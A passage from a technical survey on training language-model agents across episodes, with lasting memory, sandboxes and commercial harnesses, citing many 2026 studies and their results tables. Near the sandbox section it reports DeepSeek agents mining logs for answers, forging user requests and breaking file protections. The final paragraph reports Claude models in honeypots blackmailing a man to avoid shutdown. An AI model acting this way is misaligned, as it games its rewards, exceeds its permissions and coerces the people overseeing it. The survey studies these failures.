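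False notes are a harder problem, even when no one plants them, because a model can write them itself and still succeed. In one shopping run that Luo and colleagues present, the model wrote a note to buy a cake topper as the last purchase, although the customer wanted cookies. It ignored the note, bought the cookies and earned the full reward. In a machine-learning task, the model saved an unfilled template, which the harness accepted because the file was not empty. The model then recovered by inspecting its earlier code.

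To keep an outcome reward from reinforcing such notes, a grader would have to compare each one with what happened. All-in-One Memory allows this check by linking every note to its source. In one example, an earlier system had recorded that a woman called Deborah was five years old, when the conversation was about someone called Luna. A grader could follow the link back to the original line and find the mistake.

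## Experiments that train across several episodes

Most of the experiments on trained memory gave the model one attempt at each task. Researchers have also trained models on series of episodes, so that what the model learns in one episode raises its reward in the next. Most of these series reset the environment between episodes, but a few keep the changes made in earlier episodes.

### Slow learning and fast learning

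The idea dates from *RL²*, by Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016). They noted that the best learning programs needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master an Atari game, while a human player had needed two hours of practice. They trained a neural network to act as a faster learning algorithm instead of designing one by hand.

Training is divided into trials, each a series of episodes in one fixed environment, such as a maze. After each episode the agent returns to the start, but the walls and the target stay where they were. The agent's network carries a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next, and it also receives its last action and reward as input. The software keeps the hidden state between episodes and clears it between trials. Training maximizes the reward for the whole trial, so it can reinforce exploration in the first episode that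 leads to more reward in the second.

Learning therefore happens at two speeds. Training changes the weights slowly, over many mazes. Within a trial, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to the current maze only through its hidden state.

The method worked well on small problems. With five slot machines of unknown odds and ten pulls, the network won 6.7 times on average, as often as the best hand-designed strategy, while random choice won 5.0 times. But with 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the best strategy. The same network could match that strategy when trained to imitate it, so reinforcement learning had failed to find a solution the network could represent.

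In small mazes, the agent took 52 steps on average to reach the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. Training trials had only two episodes. In longer test trials, the third, fourth and fifth episodes took 43 or 44 steps, so the agent kept most of its gain but didn't improve further. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. These results come from the best training run, and other runs varied greatly.

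### Three attempts at one puzzle

With language models, text in the context window can do the work of the hidden state. LaMer, the method by Jiang and colleagues that supplied the series objective described earlier, builds a trial as follows:

1. The model attempts a puzzle. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, the software asks it to write a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next.
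3. The software restores the puzzle to exactly the same starting position. The model tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its context.
4. The trial ends after the third attempt at the latest.

Each reflection earns the reward of the attempt that follows it, so training reinforces reflections that lead to success.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the box-pushing game Sokoban, MineSweeper, and the simulated shop WebShop. For each task, LaMer compared eight trials of up to three attempts each, while ordinary reinforcement learning compared 24 independent attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. LaMer also uses GiGPO, a refinement of GRPO, for its updates.

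| Game and attempts allowed | Untrained, plain retries | Untrained, with reflections | GRPO | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, one | 6.8 | 6.4 | 22.9 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| Sokoban, two | 9.8 | 9.8 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 52.0 |
| Sokoban, three | 12.9 | 12.1 | 27.0 | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, one | 4.5 | 5.5 | 36.3 | 52.0 | 44.1 |
| MineSweeper, two | 6.6 | 7.2 | 40.0 | 54.9 | 66.4 |
| MineSweeper, three | 8.6 | 9.8 | 40.4 | 55.1 | 74.4 |
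| WebShop, one | 1.4 | 2.7 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 67.8 |
| WebShop, two | 2.1 | 3.3 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 84.4 |
| WebShop, three | 2.3 | 3.5 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 89.1 |

LaMer's advantage is in retrying after a failure. LaMer's model solved 40 percent of the MineSweeper boards it had failed at first when it tried a second time, compared with 6 percent for GiGPO. In WebShop the figures were 52 and 5 percent. One reason is that ordinary training makes a model repeat itself, so it gains little from another attempt. In many samples of the same task, the ordinarily trained model's attempts varied the least and the untrained model's the most, with LaMer's in between.

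The ordinarily trained models apparently made each attempt without reading about earlier failures, so the table does not fully separate the effect of the training from the effect of the extra information. But the extra information alone does not seem to be enough, because the untrained model gained no more from reflections than from plain retries.

LaMer's model did better on later attempts, but on the first attempt it scored below GiGPO's model, by 7.9 points on MineSweeper and 5.6 on WebShop. A customer whose assistant gets only one chance to place an order would be better off with GiGPO's model.

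The discount between episodes and the form in which earlier attempts were kept in context both mattered a good deal. A discount of 0.6 worked best for Sokoban and WebShop, but 0.9, which gives later attempts more weight, worked better for MineSweeper. Reflections were more useful than the raw record of earlier attempts. With only the record in context, the model solved 34.8 percent of Sokoban puzzles within three attempts, a lower rate than GiGPO's. With only the reflections, it solved 56.4 percent. Its MineSweeper score was also higher with only the reflections, at 80.5 percent, than with both, at 74.4 percent.

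Jiang and colleagues then made the puzzles harder by adding boxes to Sokoban and mines to MineSweeper. Both kinds of model did worse, but the LaMer model still led by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and by 5 on the hardest MineSweeper boards. They also trained models on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested them on two others. The LaMer model succeeded at 81.0 percent of tasks that required cooling an object and putting it away, compared with 58.1 percent for ordinary reinforcement learning. For putting away two objects, the figures were 50.2 and 36.0 percent. The test chores share much of their setting with the training chores, so the result shows transfer to new tasks in a familiar environment.

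### Games that were not in training

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether in-context online learning, which means improving through interaction while the weights stay fixed, transfers to unfamiliar games. They used their method, ORBIT, to train a model on five games: rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then tested the model on navigating a maze and on Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden sequence.

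ORBIT is simpler than LaMer. Its reward is the number of episodes in which the model succeeds, with no discount for later episodes, and it does not prompt the model for reflections. It keeps the complete record of earlier episodes in context. The Qwen3 models have a context window of 32,768 tokens, so the researchers allowed only three episodes per game, and a series that exceeded the window scored zero. The test episodes were also short, with at most nine moves in the maze and three guesses in Mastermind.

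The main comparison used an 8-billion-parameter model. The control was the same model trained on the same five games with a reward for single episodes.

| Success in the third episode (%) | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 | 27 |
| Trained on single episodes | 45 | 21 |
| Trained with ORBIT | 55 | 59 |

By the third episode of Mastermind, ORBIT had more than doubled the success rate, while single-episode training had not raised it. In the maze, single-episode training produced about two thirds of ORBIT's improvement and most of its increase in exploration. After failing once, the untrained model visited 1.6 new places in the next episode, compared with 4.1 for the model trained on single episodes and 4.7 for ORBIT's model.

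The researchers also trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Larger models gained most in the third episode, and the largest sometimes did slightly worse in the first, possibly because it was using that episode to gather information. The 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time. The scores in the size comparison are somewhat optimistic, however, because the researchers picked the version of each model that succeeded most often in the third episode.

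### Ten tasks with one hidden pattern

When a series repeats one puzzle, a model that has found the answer can give it again. At work, the next task is usually different, but some patterns carry over, such as the kind of mistake a particular supplier tends to make. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built *LatentGym*, in which each series has ten different tasks that share a hidden rule, called the latent.

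In one game, the model guesses a number between 1 and 1,000, and the software replies "higher" or "lower". Halving the range each time takes about nine guesses. But in one example series of games, the number is always either 137 or 793, so a model that learns this needs only one or two guesses.

Because the researchers choose the rule, they know what there is to learn and how much learning it would help. With real tasks, flat scores could mean either that the model failed to learn or that the tasks had nothing in common. In LatentGym, researchers can change the size of the hidden set without changing the game, hint at the pattern in the prompt, or reveal the answer after each task.

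Some widely used models did poorly on these simple patterns, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is a leading model now. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept halving the range although the answers in its series were always 592, 781 or 926. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that there might be a pattern. Before its tenth task, it wrote that all earlier answers had been between 1,461 and 2,278, but its first guess was still 5,365.

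The researchers trained one version of Qwen3-8B on single tasks and another on whole series of tasks, with the total reward across the series as the score. Better play on each task should raise the first and last scores alike, whereas learning the hidden rule should raise the last score above the first. The first-task rewards below are calculated from the reported last-task rewards and percentage changes. In Secretary, the player sees 20 candidates one at a time and tries to pick the best without going back to earlier ones.

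| Game | Trained on series: first → last task | Trained on single tasks: first → last task |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.36 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.31 |
| Secretary | 0.63 → 0.78 | 0.70 → 0.72 |
| Wordle | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.24 |
| Mastermind | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.51 |
| Hangman | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Word Ladder | 0.92 → 0.93 | 0.90 → 0.88 |

In number guessing, the two models perform equally well at first and then diverge, which is good evidence of learning across tasks. In Wordle and Mastermind, most of the final difference arises because the model trained on single tasks gets worse as its context fills with earlier games, which never happened in training. These two results therefore mostly show that the other model copes better with a long history, which is useful in deployment, rather than that it learns from that history. In Hangman and Word Ladder, neither model's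 performance changes much.

A guess that succeeds on turn t earns 1 − 0.02t, so a player who halves the range perfectly but never notices a pattern would average 0.82 per task on a range of 1,000 and 0.75 on a range of 10,000. The trained model's 0.63 in the table is below both, because it guessed slowly, failed some tasks or both. A model trained on series from four games together reached 0.86 on the last number-guessing task, which would be hard to do without using the pattern.

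Mittal and colleagues separated gathering information from using it by having one model play the first part of a series and another finish it with the same history. With the finishing model held fixed, reward in the rest of the series was 1 to 17 percent higher when the series-trained model had played the first part than when the other model had. With the starting model held fixed, it was 13 to 30 percent higher when the series-trained model finished. The second gain probably includes some ordinary skill and better handling of long histories, so it overstates how much the model had learned about using evidence.

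When familiar games were given new hidden rules, series training still beat single-task training in five of six games. The exception was Secretary, where the new rule always put the best candidate last. Transfer to unfamiliar games is harder to judge. Models trained on three games scored an average of 14 percent more than the untrained model on a fourth, but they weren't compared with single-task training. In number guessing, the transferred model's reward fell by 9 percent over the series. ORBIT's Mastermind result is stronger evidence of transfer between games because it includes a comparison with single-task training.

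Models told only "success" or "failure" after each training task did better overall than models that were also shown the right answer, because the models shown answers did much worse when the test didn't provide them. Customers seldom supply the right answer, so a developer who provides it in training could end up with a model that performs worse in actual use.

### When the world doesn't reset

In all these series, what the model does in one episode doesn't change the environment in the next. LaMer and ORBIT restore the same puzzle, and LatentGym changes the task. The experiments therefore reward learning from a record of earlier episodes (close to condition b), but the model's actions have no lasting effects on the world (condition c). The six-purchase shopping tasks by Luo and colleagues come a little closer to condition c, because later purchases have to suit earlier ones.

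Whether the environment resets between episodes affects which strategies work. If a Minesweeper board resets, clicking on a mine uses up one attempt and reveals where the mine is. In WebShop, an agent can reasonably buy a doubtful product to find out whether it is right, but a real shop would ship it. Training on episodes that reset can therefore favour experiments that would be expensive or irreversible in deployment.

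Much of the 2026 work on lasting state tests models without training them. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared research agents that kept their state between tasks with agents that started each task afresh. Keeping state generally helped the agents find useful solutions earlier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited substantially, but the effect varied between models and kinds of task. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) arranges existing benchmark tasks that share an environment into streams, including 22 bug fixes from one code library.

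Lasting state can also preserve mistakes. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests personal assistants in simulated worlds lasting 60 days, one agent misread a rejection as an instruction to wait for another document, saved that reading in its memory, and was still waiting days later. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) reset the code environment once in the middle of long data-analysis tasks. The reset helped on tasks where the agent scored low without it and hurt on tasks where the agent scored high. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers grouped the tasks by those no-reset scores, and unusually low or high scores tend to move towards the average on a second run.

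A few groups have trained models in environments where changes carry over between episodes. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains on phones, where a complete reset takes several minutes. The software therefore only returns to the home screen between episodes, so changed files and copied text can remain. The paper treats this leftover state as useful noise. Its first experiments still included periodic full resets, because accumulated changes could make some tasks trivial. For example, a file that the model is asked to create might already exist from an earlier episode.

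In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to run a simulated clothing shop in which events continue whether or not the agent acts. Training on five tasks raised the model's average score on other tasks from 0.136 to 0.373. The model improved at running the shop, but this before-and-after comparison does not show whether training with events that continue without the agent caused the improvement.

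### Inheriting a codebase

In *CoReMem*, Li, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained models on chains of programming tasks in which each task starts from the code that the previous one left. The only record of the earlier session that is kept is a short memory, written before the next task is known.

To decide what the memory should contain, the researchers gave the next session the full record of the previous one and removed one part at a time. The next session needed more steps when they removed the commands or the code that the earlier model had read, but removing the earlier model's reasoning added no steps and reduced token use. They therefore kept mainly file locations and test commands. This memory was 6 percent as long as the full record and saved as many steps.

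Training then compares sessions that start from the same inherited code. Some have the right memory, some have none, and one has a memory from a different project. A session that solves the task always earns more reward than one that fails, and it earns more if it takes fewer steps. The difference in average reward between sessions with and without the right memory measures the memory's value. The algorithm adds this value to the credit for steps that used a location or command from the memory.

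| Qwen3.8-27B | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory, untrained | 21.0 | 35.1 | 32,200 |
| ReasoningBank memory, untrained | 25.2 | 34.3 | 67,500 |
| CoReMem memory, untrained | 23.4 | 31.8 | 32,400 |
| CoReMem memory, trained | 25.7 | 29.2 | 28,500 |

The memory and the training each contributed about half of the 4.7-point gain. An untrained model with ReasoningBank, an existing memory system, solved almost as many tasks but used more than twice as many tokens, so the clearer benefit is efficiency. The extra credit also made the model less likely to be misled. A memory from the wrong project added 0.3 steps, compared with 2.1 without that credit.

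CoReMem covers only part of condition (c). The model learns to work in code that someone else has changed, but its reward depends only on the current task, and an untrained copy of the model writes the memories. Training therefore gives the model no reason to leave clean code for its successor. It also gives the model no reason to leave a fault behind so that it can be rewarded twice, which was the worry about rewarding a whole series.

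### Ninety days in one business

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) extends the reward to later effects of the model's own decisions. In their simulation, SMB Bench, a model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over 90 days. Each morning it starts with an empty context and its own notes. When shelves are empty, the records don't show what shoppers would have bought. Restaurants that receive short deliveries may order less in later weeks. The model can avoid short deliveries by buying the missing stock from local suppliers at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

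The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter, minus a deduction for orders that neglected customers are likely to withhold in the 28 days after the quarter ends. The deduction keeps the model from raising its score by neglecting customers in the last week. This is one way to score the later effects of a model's actions without running another episode.

The researchers first tested 16 leading models, and only three earned more on average than a simple fixed rule for buying. The models often recognized a problem but didn't act on it. Customers reacted to shortages in 323 quarters. The models connected falling orders with their own short deliveries in 69 of those quarters, and protected all the customers within three days of writing that down in only 12.

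For training, the researchers restored states saved on mornings between day 60 and day 85 of earlier runs by leading models. Qwen3.8-27B played from each state to the end of the quarter four times. The four continuations shared the same past and the same future random events, so they could be compared fairly even though the world never resets within the quarter. A continuation earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise.

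Using the profit itself as the reward worked less well. A crashed run counted as a loss of $65,000, so one crash in a group made the other three runs look excellent, even if all three had performed badly. With profit as the reward, the share of runs that finished fell from 100 to 69 percent, compared with 94 percent for the simpler reward.

The researchers then ran the trained and untrained models for 12 quarters each in a business that neither had seen.

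| Result per quarter | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times the model withdrew customer protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Recognized the effect of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |

Training made the model more consistent without making it noticeably better at diagnosis. The profit difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance. The training run was also very small, with four updates and 64 continuations in total.

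The trained model kept its promises to customers, but it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. It held less than a day's stock on average, although suppliers took 1.3 days to deliver. Bansal and colleagues think a rule in the prompt limiting stock was partly responsible. Training was also poorly suited to correcting the habit, because every continuation began on day 60 or later, so the model got no practice at managing stock in the first two months.

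## What the added conditions cost in compute and engineering

The training run on the simulated wholesaler had only four updates, and the team of number-sorting agents cost about $50 to train. For a large commercial model, longer histories and extra agents increase the amount of text the model must generate, the time each rollout takes and the number of simulated computers that must keep running.

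### The cost of one comparison

Zhang estimates the cost of a rollout for an orchestrator with K subagents as

C_rollout ≈ Σ_i ( L_i·c_tok + T_i·c_tool ) + C_orch

Subagent i processes L_i tokens, each adding c_tok to the total, and makes T_i tool calls, each adding c_tool, mostly in waiting time. C_orch covers the orchestrator's own tokens and the work of combining results. GRPO compares several rollouts of the same prompt, so this total applies to each rollout in the group.

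Suppose an agent uses 50,000 tokens per task and GRPO compares eight rollouts. The table leaves out tool calls and the orchestrator.

| Setup | Tokens per comparison |
|---|---|
| One agent, one task | 0.4 million |
| One agent, a series of ten tasks | 4 million |
| 100 agents, one task | 40 million |

An update on 32 different tasks would take 12.8 million tokens with one agent and 1.28 billion with a hundred. Over 10,000 updates, roughly the length of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, the total would be 128 billion tokens with one agent and 12.8 trillion with a hundred.

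The hundredfold increase applies only if each subagent does as much work as the single agent did. If the hundred agents split the original 50,000 tokens evenly, the comparison still uses 0.4 million tokens. If each agent also reads 5,000 tokens of shared background, it uses 4.4 million. Zhang warns of a related mistake in reading company reports. Moonshot's figure of 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6 is a total for the whole swarm, so multiplying it by the 300 subagents would overstate the number of steps.

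A series of ten tasks takes more compute than a single task, but it also produces ten rewards. The main drawback is that a series takes longer to run. A developer can run ten separate tasks at once, but the tasks in a series have to run in order because each one starts from what the previous one left.

### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in a batch to finish before it updates the model. If eight machines run one rollout each, and seven of the rollouts take ten minutes each while the eighth takes an hour, the machines are busy for an average of only 27 percent of that hour.

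Real workloads can be this uneven. In *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report the lifetimes of 30,000 containers, which are sandboxes that share their host machine's operating-system kernel. The median was 17.4 minutes, but the longest-lived 1 percent lasted more than three hours. If the durations of 256 rollouts were drawn at random from that distribution, there would be a 92 percent chance that at least one rollout lasted more than three hours. The sample mixes many kinds of work, so durations would probably vary less in a batch of similar tasks.

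Some developers of long-running agents, including Amazon and Cursor, train asynchronously, so that some machines generate rollouts while others update the model. GRPO complicates this because it can't calculate advantages until the last rollout in a group has finished. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the groups, so no rollout has to wait for others. APRIL, one of the systems reviewed in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), sets unfinished rollouts aside and resumes them in a later round. According to codepointer, Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, pausing generation once a set fraction of the rollouts had finished and continuing the rest in the next round.

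The drawback is staleness, which means that the trainer learns from text that an older version of the model wrote. If the trainer updates the model every ten minutes, a three-hour rollout that keeps its original weights is 18 versions out of date when it finishes. The current model might no longer make the same choices, so the results of those choices are a less reliable guide to how it should change.

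Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how much staleness training can tolerate. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics problems and sent new weights to the machines generating rollouts only every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table shows how many updates passed before the reward collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

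| Updates between weight transfers | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5×10⁻⁷ | Rate 2×10⁻⁷ | Rate 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In the table, the product of the interval and the learning rate is at most 1.6×10⁻⁶ for every stable run and at least 3.2×10⁻⁶ for every run that collapsed. Doubling the interval from 8 to 16 halved the highest tested learning rate that remained stable. Asynchronous training keeps the machines busy, but it may require a lower learning rate, which would offset part of the time saved.

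Unstable runs can also look healthy at first. Some runs of the 3-billion-parameter model improved on both training and test problems, then lost those gains. Lowering the learning rate sometimes only delayed the collapse. With an interval of 32, a run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ failed after 320 updates, while one with a rate of 8×10⁻⁸ (an interval-times-rate product of 2.56×10⁻⁶) was still stable after about 1,400. A trial of 200 updates would have missed the failure, and developers whose rollouts use a lot of compute have a strong reason to keep trials short.

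These exact thresholds won't apply to large agents, because the models were small and used no tools, and the researchers deliberately left out corrections for staleness. The recorded collapse times are also more regular than the underlying process, because a collapse could show up only when new weights reached the machines generating rollouts.

*Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens GRPO's clipping limit only for the most outdated tokens. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes discarding finished rollouts, most outdated first, when too many are waiting. Long rollouts tend to be the most outdated, so such a rule could remove the long tasks that the developer added on purpose.

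Cursor instead updates the weights while a rollout is still running. In the three-hour example, if the agent switches to each new version as it appears, its first tokens are still 18 versions old at the end, but its last are current and the average is about nine versions old. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes transferring only the changes to the weights after every training step. These changes compress to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Later versions have to continue from plans that earlier versions produced. Something similar happened in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, when a newer model took over midway, so training this way may be useful.

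### Three production sandbox systems

Tool use requires somewhere to run the tools. One unit of DSec, DeepSeek's sandbox system, has nearly 160 machines and serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with up to 380,000 running at once. It can create more than 5,000 sandboxes a second, and a single job may request 32,000.

Few machines are needed because sandboxes are mostly idle. About 90 percent of them use, on average, no more than 5 percent of the processor capacity they request. One machine has run 3,200 containers at a time, or 800 microVMs (small virtual machines with their own kernels).

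Running many different environments is harder than running many sandboxes. In one week, the environments in use took up more than 130 terabytes, and half of the container images (the files a container starts from) served three or fewer sandboxes within a job. Sandboxes read only 4 to 13 percent of the data in a sample of these images, so DSec fetches files when a sandbox first opens them. In a test with 8,192 containers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes this way, compared with more than an hour when each machine downloaded complete images first. Training with lasting changes, condition (c), would reduce image reuse further, because each rollout that inherits its own altered codebase needs its own starting image.

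*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes Amazon's system, which created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. At most 11,858 ran at once. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, half the sandboxes were usable after 116 seconds and all were usable after 308. A single sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds to create, or 3.7 seconds with network protections. The system reserves each sandbox's full processor and memory allowance for as long as the sandbox exists, although the model spends 74 to 91 percent of that time generating its next action.

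Kimi K3's runtime, AgentENV, pauses sandboxes during these waits. Moonshot used it to create 51.2 million sandboxes from 1.5 million images for training and evaluation. According to codepointer, saving a sandbox's state takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. The project page, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, reports pauses under 100 milliseconds. It also reports that sandboxes in production have been allotted 9.6 times their machines' physical memory, while codepointer cites a figure of 6.5 times from the K3 report. The page may describe a newer version.

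| System | Sandboxes | Start-up | Between tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSec | 3 million a day per unit | Over 5,000 created a second | Idle ones share machines; pauses when a training job stops |
| Sandman | 3.1 million in two weeks | 10,000 usable in 308 seconds | Keeps its full allowance |
| AgentENV | 51.2 million for Kimi K3 | Under 50 milliseconds from a saved state | Can pause in about 0.1 seconds |

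The start-up figures aren't directly comparable. Amazon counts a sandbox as started only when it is ready for commands, while AgentENV's figure applies only when a saved state already exists. Huang and colleagues' evaluation doesn't cover how long DSec takes to pause or resume a sandbox.

### What cheap copies make possible

Saved states also let a trainer make several copies of one environment, which is necessary for branching at every turn or replaying a session from one saved memory. AgentENV can split a running sandbox into as many as 16 sandboxes, according to Open Source For You. Moonshot also uses copies for grading, so the tests can't alter the original. A research system, *DeltaBox* (2026), starts up to 64 rollouts from one saved state in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and returns to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. *BunshinRL* (2026) copies the workspace to run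 a predicted tool call before the model makes it.

Fast copies don't reduce the compute needed to generate each branch's tokens. They also shorten a rollout very little if inference takes up nearly all of its time. For K3, inference could take up about 98 percent of a sandbox's lifetime, so even an instantaneous sandbox would save only about 2 percent. At Amazon, the saving could be 9 to 26 percent.

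Reports differ on how much sandboxes slow training down. *NitroBox* treats creating, running and resetting containers as an important part of rollout time. *LEGO-RL* (2026) finds that set-up and grading take little time on average but are occasionally very slow. Both can be true, since set-up takes a smaller share of rollout time when tasks are longer. Even then, one very slow start can delay a whole group of rollouts.

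Long rollouts also have to be able to resume after interruptions. DeepSeek regularly stops training jobs to free its graphics processors for other work. Before DeepSeek-V4.1, stopping a job ended the program running the agent but left the sandbox intact, and the software had to reconstruct the rollout from a log of commands. Since DeepSeek-V4.1, the agent's program has run outside the training job, so the job can reconnect to it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) had already introduced resumable rollouts as part of training on sequences of a million tokens. Cursor saves the memory of its sandboxes partway through rollouts so that they, too, can resume after an interruption.

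Amazon's team found that the usual commands for restoring a code repository don't fully reset an environment. They leave installed packages and running processes as they are, so Sandman checks these separately before reusing a grading sandbox. Of 500 reference solutions to SWE-bench tasks, 15 got different verdicts under different grading conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outbound network access.

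Leftover data can reveal answers. DeepSeek's agents searched log files for answers and tried to forge user requests through the platform's internal channels. One agent tried to get around file protections with a disk operation that swaps the contents of two files, and damaged the file system so badly that it shut down. Developers who reset the environment after each episode can at least remove what the agent left there. If they want notes and code to carry over, they need a way to keep useful memory without keeping copied answers.

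### Training in the deployed harness

A commercial harness is awkward to train in because it manages the model's context itself. It may summarize the history, start subagents or insert instructions, and ordinary training software has no access to these steps. Researchers often write a simplified harness instead, which brings back the gap in condition (e).

Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForge RL*, leave the harness unchanged and place a proxy between it and the model:

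1. The software starts each rollout in its own container on a cloud service, with the real harness inside.
2. Whenever the harness calls the model, the proxy passes the prompt to the model being trained and records both the prompt and the reply.
3. At the end, a grader scores the result.
4. The software turns the recorded pairs into training examples, each with the final reward, and an ordinary training program updates the model.

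This method works with any harness that can send its model calls to the proxy, but the trainer loses some control. Harnesses count turns differently, and Codex offers no way to limit them, so Yu and colleagues limit the running time instead. They discard every rollout that ends in a timeout, network fault or crash, because a correct beginning might otherwise get a bad score. Discarding these rollouts wastes compute and means that a model isn't penalized for working too slowly. Cursor tried leaving out rollouts that exceeded its length limit, saw no benefit in small tests, and kept them.

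A university group could use this method. Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on eight B200 processors, using eight tasks and eight rollouts per task in each update. The tasks were office jobs such as reading email and updating support tickets. The model first learned to imitate 892 successful runs by a stronger model, then went through reinforcement learning on 343 further tasks. The reinforcement learning raised the share of ClawEval tasks it solved in all three attempts from 21.7 to 31.7 percent. The share it solved at least once rose less, from 52.1 to 55.9 percent, so most of the gain was in reliability.

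Training in the real harness ties the model to software that will change. In Zhang's analysis, the harness determines both what the model sees and which actions it can take, so training through a different harness effectively produces a different policy. Renaming a tool may have little effect, but changing the memory layout can matter a great deal, as it did for the shopping agent whose success fell to zero when it could keep only one file. Yu and colleagues found that training carries over between similar harnesses and that some harnesses are much harder to learn than others.

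A developer can prepare for harness changes by training a model in several harnesses, but the model then gets less practice in each. Yu and colleagues assigned each task one of four harnesses, so an even split would leave about 86 tasks per harness. Cursor trains for a single product but has to update its shadow copy whenever the product changes. It also runs a fixed version of the whole product for each evaluation, so results from before a change apply to a harness that customers no longer use.

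### From a hundred steps to four thousand

In Zhang's survey, academic methods for training teams mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps. Moonshot reports up to 1,500 steps for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. Zhang found no open academic method that reports training on runs as long as Moonshot's.

Training compute can grow faster than the length of a rollout. In the earlier toy model, where n equal decisions share one score, the number of rollouts needed to detect the effect of one decision grows in proportion to n. Each rollout also has n steps, so the total number of steps grows with n². Going from 100 steps per rollout to 4,000 would multiply that total by 1,600. Developers have better signals than a single final score, so the compute they need should rise less steeply, but a method that works at 100 steps may still need too much compute at 4,000.

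Zhang qualifies the comparison by noting that no one outside Moonshot has confirmed that the company trained on runs as long as it reports, and that the K2.6 figure comes from product material. Zhang also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe large teams of coding agents without saying whether they train them as teams. In one Anthropic project, 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler over about 2,000 sessions, but this is evidence only about deployment.

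The academic range is also rough. It comes from Zhang's selection of papers, with a cutoff of 4 May 2026, and it has exceptions. For example, the LEAD-RL web researchers averaged 244 critical steps per question in tests.

### Savings and the conditions they remove

Developers limit the extra compute and engineering work in several ways, but most of these methods remove part of a condition that the training was meant to add.

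| Saving | Why it is cheaper | What training loses |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen subagents | Only the orchestrator learns | (d): partners that adapt, and practice at being a subagent |
| Smaller subagents | Each token costs less | (d): partners as capable as those in the product |
| Summaries | The model rereads less text | (a), in part: practice with a nearly full context window |
| Short series of sessions | Rollouts finish sooner | (b) and (c): old, crowded memories and late consequences |
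| A simplified harness | It fits ordinary training software | (e): the real prompts, tools and context management |

Some of these losses are temporary. Moonshot switched to larger subagents partway through K2.5's training, which restored the subagents' ability, but their weights stayed frozen. Training with summaries loses little if the product also summarizes, as Cursor's does, but it loses more if customers run the model with a much larger context window than it had in training. Context-Folding, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, compresses finished parts of a task before returning to the main task, so it also gives the model less practice at finding a detail in a long, untidy history.

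Starting with short series of sessions does no lasting harm if training goes on to longer ones, and it can help, as it did with Memory-R2. But longer series take more compute. Memory-R2's global comparison uses 16 passes through the sessions, which makes 128 session runs at the 8-session stage and 512 at the 32-session stage. For an assistant that a customer uses once a day for a year, the same comparison would need 5,840 session runs, and the 365 sessions in each pass would have to run one after another.

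## Whether good conduct carries over to memory-equipped and multi-agent settings

If a model that behaves well in short, solitary tasks also behaved well with a year of notes or a team of other agents, developers could keep safety training simple and add these conditions only where they teach a skill. Researchers have partly tested whether good behavior carries over by giving models tools, a memory, other agents to talk to or a much longer task.

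### From chat to tools

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all of the environments that taught Anthropic's Claude 4 models to avoid harm were chats with a user, without tool calls. Anthropic then tested the models in honeypots, which are fictional situations where an agent with tools can reach its goal through misconduct. In one, the models learned from company emails that they were about to be shut down and that the man responsible was having an affair, and they sometimes resorted to blackmail.

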